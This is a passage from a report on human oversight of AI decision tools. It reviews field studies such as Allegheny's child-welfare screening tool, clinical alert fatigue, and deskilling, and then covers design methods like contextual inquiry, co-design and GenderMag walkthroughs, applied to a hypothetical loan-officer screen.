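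Observation has its own weaknesses. Researchers rarely know the right decision in a real case, can't plant errors that might harm a child or a patient, and struggle to tell which of many changes in the workplace caused a result. An experiment can show which of two screens helps officers catch more errors in an afternoon, but not whether they still look at the better screen six months later.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

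In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and recommend whether the county should investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, screeners have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses government records on the people named in the report. For each child, the model estimates the chance of another report and the chance that the county will remove the child from home. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the family, with no explanation of it. If a removal score reaches 18, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and screening out then requires a supervisor's approval.

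After the launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the screen had shown wrong scores for some families. Most scores were right or nearly right, but a few were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated this fault as an accidental version of a seeded-error test. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

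Screeners took notice of the tool. The county still investigated about 45 per cent of reports, but the mix of reports changed. Among families whose recalculated score qualified for the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Screeners also noticed many scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of the families whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened cases for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. Screeners found it harder to spot scores that were too high. They screened out 43 per cent of the families who had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 34 per cent of all families with the label.

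These errors are differences from the score the model should have calculated, not from the child's actual situation. Some recalculated scores also differed because the records had changed, for instance when a different adult was later identified as the perpetrator. An investigation requested by a screener could lead to such a change, which would make the screener look perceptive. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

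They suggest that the screeners succeeded because they could still listen to the caller and open the original records, which contained the correct figures, and because they had learned the job before the tool arrived. An explanation of each score might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the records.

Observation can show how a screener recognises a bad score, which decision records can't. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They found that workers pieced together the story behind the records. A family might score high because separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute. One high score seemed to come from the record of a jailed father who had no contact with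 the child. Another case scored low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting, and the tool had no information about the visit.

Workers formed their mental models of how the tool works and when it fails mostly by guesswork. Administrators had deliberately told them little, fearing that they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners therefore placed informal bets on the score before running the tool, or ran it with and without one relative to see what changed. They correctly inferred that younger children raise the score, but some thought that every additional person raises it, when additional children lower it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

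Some workers also followed the tool when they disagreed with it. They knew an analytics team met monthly to discuss overrides of the mandatory label, and they believed there was an unspoken limit on how many they could make. Each override also required a written reason, which the designers intended to prompt reflection and let workers report faults, but workers found writing it tedious. Some who received replies felt that administrators had only explained why the score was right, and they stopped giving feedback. An analyst who saw only the log would count these cases as reliance on the tool and might recommend a clearer explanation or a warning about automation bias, neither of which would help a worker who already thinks the score is wrong.

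The early evidence of independent judgment may be out of date. De-Arteaga and colleagues' data end in December 2017, and the workers whom Kawakami and colleagues met believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before. Five of the 13 had never done their current job without it. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), however, the workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores.

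The county has revised the model over the years. In 2018, it added the broad type of allegation at the workers' request and stopped using public welfare records. This description is accurate up to 2022, and the county may have changed the screen or the override rules since then.

### Clinical alert fatigue

Hospital prescribing software interrupts a doctor with an alert when an order might conflict with another drug, an allergy or a kidney problem. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when too many alerts turn out not to matter. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Tahmina Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in 2020 and found a range of 46 to 96 per cent.

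High override rates do not prove that doctors are careless. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. If 10 of 100 alerts matter, a doctor who heeds only those 10 has an override rate of 90 per cent. A doctor who heeds 10 at random has the same rate but misses, on average, nine of the important alerts.

Repetition seems to cause much of the damage. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that a clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient were a particular problem, but clinicians did not gradually tire of a newly introduced alert. The bank would face a similar problem if it showed a warning about incomplete income on every self-employed applicant's file,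 even when the officer had already entered a full year's figures.

Changing the form of an alert can have a large effect. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues made it very difficult for clinicians to prescribe a common antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. Clinicians dropped the order in 57 per cent of these cases, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the restriction had made four patients wait too long for a drug they needed. In a second trial, the same group tested a milder change for a different pair of drugs. Clinicians dropped 25 per cent of orders after an alert that required an active response and 28 per cent after the standard alert, so the change brought no improvement.

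Asking for a reason worked better in a trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. When clinicians ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that didn't need one, they saw a prompt to justify it in writing. Their justification went into the patient's record, which showed if they had given none. Over 18 months, unnecessary prescribing fell by seven percentage points more than in practices without the prompt. An alert that only suggested other treatments had no clear effect.

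Allegheny's screeners also had to write reasons, but considered it a waste of time, possibly because the reasons went to administrators who seldom gave a useful answer. In the medical case, other clinicians could read the justification in the patient's record. The medical prompt also applied to a narrow mistake on which guidelines were clear, whereas a screener might have good reasons for an override that no guideline covers.

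### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) examines what oversight was like for the people doing it, whereas most research on alerts counts responses. At a German university, 159 students on a statistics course used an AI learning assistant to discuss their exercises. Besides teaching and marking, the course's eight tutors each had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week, identify poor behaviour by the assistant and write feedback on how it should have answered. The students produced 2,493 interactions during the term, so most went unread.

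The researchers followed the tutors for three months, and one researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings without taking part. At four points, the tutors filled in questionnaires about their psychological needs, the character of the work and the usability of the interface. The researchers treated the answers only as supporting evidence, because eight people are too few for statistical tests. The tutors also attended workshops after six and twelve weeks, where they wrote down their experiences and sorted them into themes in groups of four.

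In the first workshop, tutors said they had enough freedom and a manageable workload. But they complained that the work was repetitive, that it kept them apart from students and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes based on these complaints and on the group's earlier design workshops.

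| Change | What it gave the tutors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | A way to choose conversations, for instance by length | Tutors valued the control and could pick the more interesting ones |
| Peer sharing | A page for discussing conversations with other tutors | Tutors valued the contact, and one described "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Comments on the feedback they had written | Welcome, but one tutor wanted comments more often and sooner |
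| Save for later | A list of conversations to return to | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | A way to write to the student concerned | Allowed more direct corrections, but students could not reply |
| Revised assistant | New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Made the purpose clearer, but tutors wanted continuous improvement |

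The filter and peer sharing were the clearest successes. However, the tutors had only about three weeks with the changes and received all six at once, without a comparison group. All but one tutor gave higher ratings for mastery, which included having clear goals and getting feedback. Although the tutors praised peer sharing, all but one rated the task the same or worse for connecting with other people. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new page made tutors more aware of the contact they lacked. With so few tutors, the ratings may also have shifted for unrelated reasons, such as approaching exams.

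No interface change resolved the tutors' doubts about whether their work mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it changed the assistant, so the researchers used the feedback only once, for the revision in week nine, and a progress display would have had little to show. In Allegheny, too, workers lost interest in reporting faults when they saw nothing come of it. An interface can show overseers what happened to their reports only if somebody has acted on them.

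The tutors also lacked an agreed standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. An interface can display a standard and show where two tutors disagree, but the teaching staff have to decide how much help the assistant should give. Similarly, officers at the bank can't consistently correct the tool's treatment of seasonal workers until someone decides how much weight to give a bad winter.

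Faas and colleagues studied the quality of the work and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. The filter could have reduced that number, since a mistake in a dull conversation is easy to miss if everyone picks the interesting conversations. An organisation that adopts such a filter could still assign each overseer a few cases at random.

### Loss of skill and attention

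Overseers also change as they use a tool. The best measured example of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight these growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

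A drop of that size would rarely occur by chance. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients or doctors, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could account for some of it. The drop was in performance without the AI, a skill an overseer needs to notice when the AI has missed something.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues followed skill and attention for a year in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation (*From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, 2026). A North American hospital system had introduced a tool that drafts treatment plans, which specialists review and adjust. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who work out how to aim the radiation. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

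Planning was 15 per cent faster and the plans were slightly better, according to the hospital's figures. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the tool's version. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting", because he less often sensed that something was wrong with a plan. Staff remained more watchful with unusual cases, though less experienced colleagues sometimes trusted the tool on those too.

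By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said that they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the tool, it took longer than it used to. This test was informal and had no measured baseline, so the evidence for lost skill is mainly self-report. Self-reports can also miss a decline in attention, because people can describe only the lapses they noticed. The same limitation applies to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which asked users of AI assistants about times when they had done little checking.

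Midway through the study, Ehsan and colleagues added a panel that showed which coworkers had changed earlier plans, when and why. Participants said the panel reminded them to question the tool and taught them facts the tool lacked, such as a foreign patient's visa limits. Managers could not see the entries, which may have made people more willing to record disagreement than the workers in Allegheny were. The researchers did not test whether the panel led anyone to catch more errors.

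The panel fits the argument in Banks's opinion essay *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026) that good oversight depends on relationships among colleagues. Banks warns that people may stop asking one another for advice when an AI's output looks certain. But colleagues are a useful check only if they look at the evidence themselves. Officers who had all learned from the same tool could confirm one another's mistakes about the roofer.

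A few of the hospital's staff kept in practice on their own initiative. One made at least one plan a week without the tool. Another organised a weekly bet, similar to the Allegheny screeners' bets, in which whoever best predicted the tool's plan won a free coffee. Predicting a tool's output is not the same as judging it, so working without the tool is better practice for an overseer, though it uses up some of the time the tool saves.

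Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and cases that demand deep skill, where oversight matters most. They propose remedies such as asking, at high-stakes moments, what assumption an approval rests on. This is a position paper based on evidence of this kind, so it is not further evidence that skills decline. Passi also co-wrote the radiation oncology study.

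### Cognitive style in the field

None of these field studies measured cognitive style. Faas and colleagues gave the tutors questionnaires four times but did not ask about need for cognition or problem-solving styles. Kawakami and colleagues recorded workers' experience, as did Ehsan and colleagues. De-Arteaga and colleagues pooled the screeners' decisions for analysis.

People in the same job still reacted differently. After the changes to their interface, the tutors' ratings of how stimulating the work was spread further apart, so the new version may have suited some better than others. Cognitive style could be the reason, but so could interest in AI or the demands of a tutor's own courses, and splitting eight people at the median leaves only four in each group. Similarly, the physicist who organised the coffee bets may have done so out of enjoyment of effortful thinking or for an unrelated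 reason.

A bank could test whether officers with different cognitive styles start out catching different shares of errors, and whether some stop checking sooner than others. It could invite officers at many branches to complete a style questionnaire before a new AI tool arrives, then plant a few errors in their work every month for a year.

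## Finding out what different users need

By planting errors every month, a bank could learn how many its officers miss, but not what they would need on the screen to catch more. Designers call finding out what users need elicitation. They observe users, interview them or design with them, then turn what they learn into requirements.

### The design cycle

The main international standard for this work is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019), which the International Organization for Standardization reviewed and confirmed as current in 2025. The standard describes four activities, which a design team repeats as often as necessary. The team describes the context of use (the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings), specifies what the users require, produces a design and evaluates it.

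At the bank, the context includes the forty files a day, the separate system that holds the tax returns and the officers' different cognitive styles. One requirement might be that officers can see which documents the tool has used. The designers would sketch a screen that lists them, try it with officers and go back to whichever step the results cast doubt on. If officers understand the list but never have time to open the documents, the designers need to look at the context again, because a clearer list won't help.

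The standard defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals. If the bank's only goal is to decide forty files a day, a screen that makes officers agree with recommendations faster counts as effective, so the bank also has to make catching wrong recommendations a goal. The standard also covers stakeholders, such as the roofer, who have an interest in a system whether or not they use it.

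### Watching people work and asking about past decisions

Contextual inquiry, which Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt popularised in the 1990s, is one of the best-known methods for finding out what users need. A researcher sits with people at their workplace and asks about their work as they do it. The researcher might see an officer copy incomes into a spreadsheet because the screen shows only one month at a time. People seldom mention such habits in an interview, since they no longer notice them.

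Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for describing the judgments behind skilled work. It includes the critical decision method, an interview technique that Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s through research on firefighters. The interviewer asks the person to describe a real incident in which their skill made a difference, then goes over it with them several times. After establishing the order of events, the interviewer asks what the person noticed at each decision, what they expected to happen and what else they considered. The interviewer finishes with hypothetical questions, such as what a beginner would have done.

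A loan officer might recall approving a ski instructor whom the tool had recommended refusing. If she explains that she looked for the same summer dip in income in several years' tax returns, the designers learn which clue to show colleagues who don't know to look for it.

Neither method is good at finding errors that nobody noticed. The researcher usually knows less about lending than the officer, and the officer can't recount a mistake that she still believes was a good decision. To find these errors, the bank could choose the cases and hold the same interview about planted errors that the officer missed, or about approved loans that later defaulted. An underwriter should check the defaulted files first, because a loan can default even when approving it was a sound decision.

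People can also misread an explanation without realising it. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants had two minutes to study an AI explanation, then answered four questions using only the information in it. They did this with three types of explanation, none of which contained enough information to answer all four questions correctly. This can reveal more than asking whether an explanation is clear, because anyone who confidently answers a question that the explanation doesn't cover has read something into it. The bank could show officers the feature weights for the roofer and ask how much he earns in summer, where the right answer is that the weights don't show it.

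### The explanation question bank

Designers can also start from the questions that users want an AI tool to answer. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a question bank, a list of such questions based on what existing explanation techniques could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what their users asked. The interviews produced 170 questions, 124 of which fitted the list's nine categories. Another 22 applied only to particular products, and the remaining 24 led to additions to the list, such as questions about how a system changes over time.

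The table applies the nine categories to the roofer's file.

| Category | What the officer might ask | Would a true answer expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the tool learn from? | Only if it shows a lack of seasonal workers |
| Output | What does a score of 38 mean? | No |
| Performance | How often is the tool wrong? | Only if the answer separates types of work |
| How | What does the tool weigh most heavily? | It would direct her to income |
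| Why | Why does it recommend refusal? | It would direct her to income |
| Why not | Why doesn't it recommend approval? | It would direct her to income |
| What if | What if his income were 30% higher? | Yes, if she compares the figure with his tax returns |
| How to be that | What would change the result to approval? | Yes, if she makes the same comparison |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the refusal? | Probably not |

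None of these questions covers which of the roofer's own documents the tool has left out, because the Input category is about training data. A team could answer all nine truthfully and never mention the missing nine months. Liao and colleagues invite designers to extend the list, and a lending team should add a question about which of the applicant's documents the tool left out.

The IBM designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance lowest, partly because people without technical training find accuracy figures hard to interpret. An officer may still need to know how often the tool is wrong about seasonal workers, even if they never ask. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that they heard about users' questions only through designers, all at one company.

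In a later project, researchers interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a planned tool for predicting events such as unplanned hospital stays (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*). The interviewers discussed how participants currently judged a patient's risk, then asked them to imagine the tool and say what questions they would have about it. They also asked why each question mattered and what a good answer would look like. One participant asked why the developers had chosen their model. Her explanation showed that she wanted to know when to rely on her own experience instead, so a technical description alone would not have helped her.

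People who have only imagined using a tool may not foresee what will confuse them. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, had 12 art historians think aloud while they used an AI image search for their own research. The researchers didn't prompt them to ask for explanations, and afterwards compared what they said with the question bank. They found 11 questions missing from the bank, including what a particular button does, how updates have affected the system and whether it learns from the user's actions. A loan officer might ask that last question after overriding a recommendation. The researchers also had trouble telling some of the existing questions apart. Their participants were searching for pictures, so the study doesn't show what people need to catch a wrong recommendation.

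### Four workshops on AI-graded tests

In co-design, users describe their work and help design the interface. Faas and colleagues used this method in their 2025 workshops on checking grades assigned by an AI system. There were four groups of three participants, two of computer science students and two of psychologists (doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher). All had graded tests before, but hardly any had used AI to do it.

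Each group met twice, for two hours each time. In the first session, participants checked the marks, reflected on the experience individually and then sorted their notes into themes together. In the second, they thought of solutions individually, discussed them, and built a paper model of their ideal screen.

Most participants first tried to regrade every answer, but they did not have enough time. Participants then described other approaches. One was to work out where the AI was weak and look for points it had awarded unjustly, such as in answers with full marks. Another was to protect students who would fail because of a harsh mark. Some participants preferred to check the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable.

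Looking for undeserved points finds marks that are too high, while protecting students near the pass mark finds marks that are too low. A loan officer using one of the equivalent approaches might look only for wrong approvals or only for wrong refusals. Picking enjoyable cases has no obvious connection with where the errors are. The choice of approach also affected how people felt. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students, while another in the same group had a better experience trying to prevent unfair fails.

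Faas and colleagues identified four needs. Participants wanted to understand their role, because the tests' familiar layout led them to go back to grading. They wanted to know what the AI could do and how it reached its marks. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully, and to have contact with other people or with the AI.

The researchers combined these needs with SMART, a model of good work by Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight. SMART stands for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. The result was twelve considerations for designers. The last column of the table adds possible equivalents for the loan officer.

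| Consideration | Example from grading | For the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| **Stimulating:** variety of skills | A mix of exercises and student mistakes | A mix of loan types |
| Meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline fails | A list of refusals just below the approval score |
| **Mastery:** understanding the AI | Its average certainty on each exercise | Its error rate for each type of work |
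| Understanding the role | No "accept" button for each answer | A note of what she must check before signing |
| Feedback | The effect of a correction on all the marks | What happened to the faults she reported |
| **Autonomous:** timing | Saving an answer for later | Setting a difficult file aside |
| Method | Sorting and filtering answers | Choosing which evidence to open first |
| **Relational:** colleagues | Sharing unusual answers | Asking another officer about a file |
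| People affected | Adding encouraging comments | Seeing the letter the applicant will receive |
| The AI | Discussing marks with a humanlike AI | Asking the tool questions in a chat |
| **Tolerable:** overload | Summary figures for planning the work | The number of files that need closer review |
| Conflicting roles | Asking the AI to mark again instead of regrading | Reporting a fault separately from deciding the loan |

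Faas and colleagues present these as points for designers to weigh, because they can conflict. For example, a humanlike AI may make the task less lonely but increase bias. Some of the groups' ideas would cause problems at the bank. Two groups replaced the decision on each answer with a single button to finish the task. A loan officer must sign every file, and this button would let her approve refusals she had not opened. If she could only ask the tool to reconsider, she would lose the power to override it that Article 14 requires.

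The workshops had only 12 participants, all students or academics aged 20 to 32, who used the AI's marks for just 20 minutes. Faas and colleagues did not report how many wrong marks the participants found, and participants could design only for difficulties they had noticed. The considerations also draw on an existing theory, so they are not independent evidence for it. The researchers call for longer studies in other fields, and they tried some of the ideas over several weeks in a later study of tutors.

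The choice of participants limits what co-design can find. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into guiding questions for a recruitment tool. These participants can explain the system and the rules it must follow, but the recruiters who would use the tool might have raised different problems.

### Recruiting and listening to different users

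If the bank asks for volunteers to help design an AI tool, it will probably attract people who enjoy technology. It could instead send the survey of problem-solving styles to all its officers and invite people from across the range of each style to take part during paid working hours. Even two levels per style give 32 combinations, too many to fill with 12 participants, but the bank could realistically aim for at least four people towards each end of every style. Both ends should include new and experienced officers, so that differences in experience aren't mistaken for differences in style.

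*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) supports its use of 20 interviews by citing research that found 9 to 17 are often enough to cover the main themes. That many interviews may still miss a need that few people have. If one officer in ten has a particular need, there is a 28 per cent chance that a random sample of 12 officers will include nobody who has it.

Confident people can also have too much influence on the results. In the hospital project by Liao and colleagues, a participant with extensive AI experience asked 12 of the 54 questions, twice the average. The process allows teams to set priorities by counting questions, which would have given her views twice the weight of an average participant's. Teams can avoid this by counting how many people raised each topic.

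In group sessions, the bank can have everyone write down their ideas before anyone speaks, as Faas and colleagues did. A facilitator could then read the notes aloud without names. Managers should stay away, and officers with little confidence in their computer skills could meet separately first. The bank should not automatically put the most popular need first. Even if only one officer admits that she can't find the override, the bank can't rely on her oversight until she can find it.

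Participants often want incompatible things. One of the five people interviewed for *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) recommended detailed numbers for experts, and simple language, visuals or examples for everyone else. An IBM designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues said that doctors cared most about keeping their workflow intact, so every added explanation had a downside.

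The designers should ask what each person would do with the information. If a one-line reason with a link to the details would suit everyone, the designers still have to decide which details to put behind the link. The tool's full reasoning can go there, but the note about the missing nine months has to be visible without a click, because an officer who doesn't know about the gap has no reason to look for it.

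When one design can't meet two needs, the bank can test a version for each, using planted errors. If a step protects applicants but annoys officers, the bank should keep it as long as the officers can manage the extra work.

### Participants with ADHD, autism or dyslexia

A sample chosen by cognitive style may include nobody with ADHD, autism or dyslexia. The bank can invite people with these conditions through staff networks, without requiring anyone to disclose a diagnosis, though one participant can't represent everyone with the same diagnosis. It can also ask all participants what would help them take part. An autistic officer may need more time to answer than a lively discussion allows. Someone with dyslexia may find it hard to write notes under time pressure, and thinking aloud while reading may overload someone with ADHD. Sending questions in advance, offering breaks and accepting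 either spoken or written answers would help many people.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* in 2021. The guide advises designers to use clear language, limit interruptions, avoid relying on users' memory and help them correct mistakes. On the loan screen, the tool's income figure could stay visible while the officer reads the tax returns, so she doesn't have to remember it.

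The W3C guide offers advice, while the W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines and EN 301 549 set requirements that an auditor can check. EN 301 549 is a European accessibility standard that public bodies use when they buy technology. Its 2021 version includes many of the W3C's criteria and lists "limited cognition, language or learning" among the needs that products should address. But a screen can meet these standards and still leave officers unable to spot a wrong recommendation, because the standards don't test for that.

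In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) argue that people with different abilities can oversee AI only if they can understand what the interface presents. Their system writes medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. Software checks each text for readability and factual consistency, and sends doubtful ones to a human reviewer. Jerry and colleagues treat a poor readability score as a reason for review, but warn that a good one doesn't prove anyone understood the text. They have not yet reported a study with users.

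Accessibility advice may also conflict with cognitive forcing. A sudden prompt to reconsider could make an officer with ADHD lose her place in the file. The forcing experiments compared people by need for cognition, not by diagnosis, so the bank would have to test such prompts with the officers affected.

### Language models as stand-ins for users

To save time on recruiting, a design team might have a language model play the part of a cautious loan officer. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai reported in 2023 that language models could reproduce the results of several classic experiments on people, but some models answered obscure numerical questions far more accurately than people do. In a test of oversight, such a model would catch errors that real officers miss.

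In a 2024 study by James Bisbee and colleagues, ChatGPT answered survey questions in the role of different Americans. Its average answers were close to those of real respondents but varied less, which is a serious fault when the aim is to learn how users differ. The study used a model that is now old, and newer ones may imitate people better.

Other problems may persist in newer models. A model that receives the screen as text will read the note "based on 3 months" however small and grey it is, and it won't be tired as a user might be after a ten-hour shift. If the team tells it to be cautious, it will draw on what people have written about cautious users. In the COBOL experiment, the model's adaptation for people who enjoy technology included greeting them as enthusiasts. Such answers may only repeat the team's own assumptions.

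Language models can still help draft planted errors or find confusing questions in an interview guide. *XAI-Arena* (2026) is about assessing the quality of explanations, which is a different task from predicting what an officer will do with one. The bank could check a model used as a stand-in for officers by asking it to predict the results of a test they have already taken. Even if the predictions were good, the bank would still need officers to test a new screen.

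### From a finding to a tested requirement

Suppose the interviews show that officers accept refusals of seasonal workers because they don't realise how little income data the tool has used. The team can turn this finding into a requirement:

*The screen lists missing data beside the recommendation, and users in each style group can name them within a minute.*

The wording "beside the recommendation" rules out a note at the bottom of the page. Testing whether someone names the missing data is easier than testing a vaguer aim, such as whether they are "aware of the tool's limits". An officer with forty files has about 11 minutes for each, so they can spare a minute. The phrase "each style group" prevents a good average from hiding a failure in one group, such as officers who follow the first promising lead. The requirement still needs a pass mark, which the bank might set at 80 per cent of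 each group.

A tester could show an officer a file for a minute, hide it and ask which data the tool lacked. Some files should have nothing missing, so that an officer can't pass by giving the same answer every time, such as "tax returns". An officer who uses read-aloud software may need an agreed, longer time limit. An officer who names the gap may still not act on it, so the bank also needs a test with planted errors.

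Suppose 10 of the 12 officers in one style group succeed. That is 83 per cent, which seems to be a pass, but another 12 officers from the same group could do better or worse. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate the range of true success rates that fit such a result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who succeeded, n is the number of people tested, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 10/12 and n = 12, the result is 0.752 ± 0.201, or about 55 to 95 per cent. The bank can't tell whether little more than half the group can name the missing data or nearly everyone can.

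| Successes in one style group | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 83% | 55% to 95% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| 50 of 60 | 83% | 72% to 91% |
| 55 of 60 | 92% | 82% to 96% |

Even if all 12 people in a style group succeed, the true success rate could still be below 80 per cent, so a test of this size can't certify the screen for that group. With 60 people in the group, 55 successes would be enough. The bank could test both ends of all five styles with 120 officers rather than 600, because each officer falls somewhere on the range for every style. Splitting the 120 in half on each style would put 60 people in every group.

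Small tests are much better at finding faults. If a fault affects one in three people in a group, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of six participants from that group will run into it. The bank can therefore improve the screen by testing it with a few officers at a time, and save the large test for the version it intends to introduce.

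## Checking a design with personas and walkthroughs

Every test with real officers takes them away from their files, so a design team should first remove the faults it can find by itself. It can do this with an inspection, in which evaluators look for faults without users present. They can go through a task step by step as a particular user would, which is called a walkthrough, or compare the screen with a list of guidelines. Both methods work on a sketch, before anyone has written the software.

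### The GenderMag walkthrough

GenderMag adapts an older method, the cognitive walkthrough, in which a team lists the steps that lead to a user's goal and asks at each step whether the user would take it. Because "the user" is vague, developers may picture somebody like themselves, so GenderMag gives them a persona with fixed problem-solving styles.

Abi and Tim are at opposite ends of all five styles. Pat is as cautious as Abi and, like Abi, gathers information before acting and uses technology to get a task done. But Pat has medium confidence with computers and learns by tinkering, though more reflectively than Tim. A team can change a persona's age, job, pronouns and background to match its own users, but it must keep the five styles, so it can't invent a user who would have no trouble.

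The team then chooses a task and divides it into subgoals and actions. The team can find faults only in the parts of the tool that the task covers, so if the bank's team goes through only easy approvals, it will never reach the override button. At each step, the evaluators answer three questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe", and give a reason. A "no" or "maybe" indicates a possible fault. If the reason is one of the persona's styles, the team records an inclusivity bug, which is a usability fault that affects people with that style more than others.

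Suppose the bank's team makes Abi a 45-year-old loan officer who has to decide on the roofer's application. The subgoal is to find out which months the tool's income figure covers. The action is to click on the figure, which opens a list of bank statements.

| Question | Answer for Abi | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will Abi have formed this subgoal? | Maybe | She likes to gather everything first, but nothing suggests that any months are missing |
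| Will she take the action? | No | The figure doesn't look like a link, and she avoids controls that might change something |
| If she does, will she know that she did the right thing? | Maybe | She sees three statements and, with little confidence in her computer skills, may think she opened the wrong list |

The team could fix all three faults by showing "Income from 3 of 12 months (December to February)" beside the recommendation, with a link labeled "View statements. This does not change the file."

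The team should then repeat the step as Tim. He would happily have clicked on the figure, but he follows the first promising lead, so he might read "84% confident" and go straight to the signature box. The note has to be close enough to the recommendation for him to see it too.

### Three teams inspect their own products

*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* reports a field study in which three teams used GenderMag on their own AI products. One team was building explanations for an AI that plays a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Another had a tool that predicts when cold will damage wine grapes, and the tool was already in use across a US state. The third was designing a dashboard for irrigating vineyards. The researchers counted only faults in the information the AI presents to users, and found 83 instances of six types. The teams repaired 47 of them.

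| Bug type | What Abi can't tell | Example | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret AI? | What the output means | The cold-damage graph shows the threshold for losing 10% of the crop, but Abi is working with the one for 50% | 27 | 14 |
| AI input↔output? | How the output relates to the input | Nothing connects the graph of the game AI's scores to squares on the board | 9 | 7 |
| AI: why should I? | Why the information is worth reading | Abi doesn't know that the soil graphs would help with irrigation | 19 | 10 |
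| AI: more info! | Whether there is enough information to rely on | A label says only that a plot is "OK" | 9 | 4 |
| AI: actionable? | What to do next | A rectangle on the soil graph gives no hint that pointing at it brings up advice | 12 | 8 |
| AI changes? | What is different from before | After a move in the game, the explanation looks the same | 7 | 4 |

The teams cited risk aversion more often than any other style. Often they meant the risk of wasting time on information that turns out to be useless. This resembles the explanation that people over-rely on AI because checking its output takes effort. Many of the repairs made information easier to understand or its benefit easier to see. The game team added a legend to its graph, made each score light up together with its square, and used arrows to mark the latest move.

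A fix can introduce new problems. The rectangle in the table was a fix that the irrigation team had added to show that the graph was interactive. When the team walked through the new version, it concluded that Abi wouldn't know what the rectangle was for, and replaced it with a picture of a tap placed at the time to irrigate.

The "OK" label shows how usability and oversight can conflict. The team worried that Abi would distrust the label and study the sensor readings instead of moving on to a dry plot. That would delay a grower, but a loan officer who distrusts a bare "OK" and opens the tax returns is doing her job. A label that satisfied her sooner could therefore be worse for oversight.

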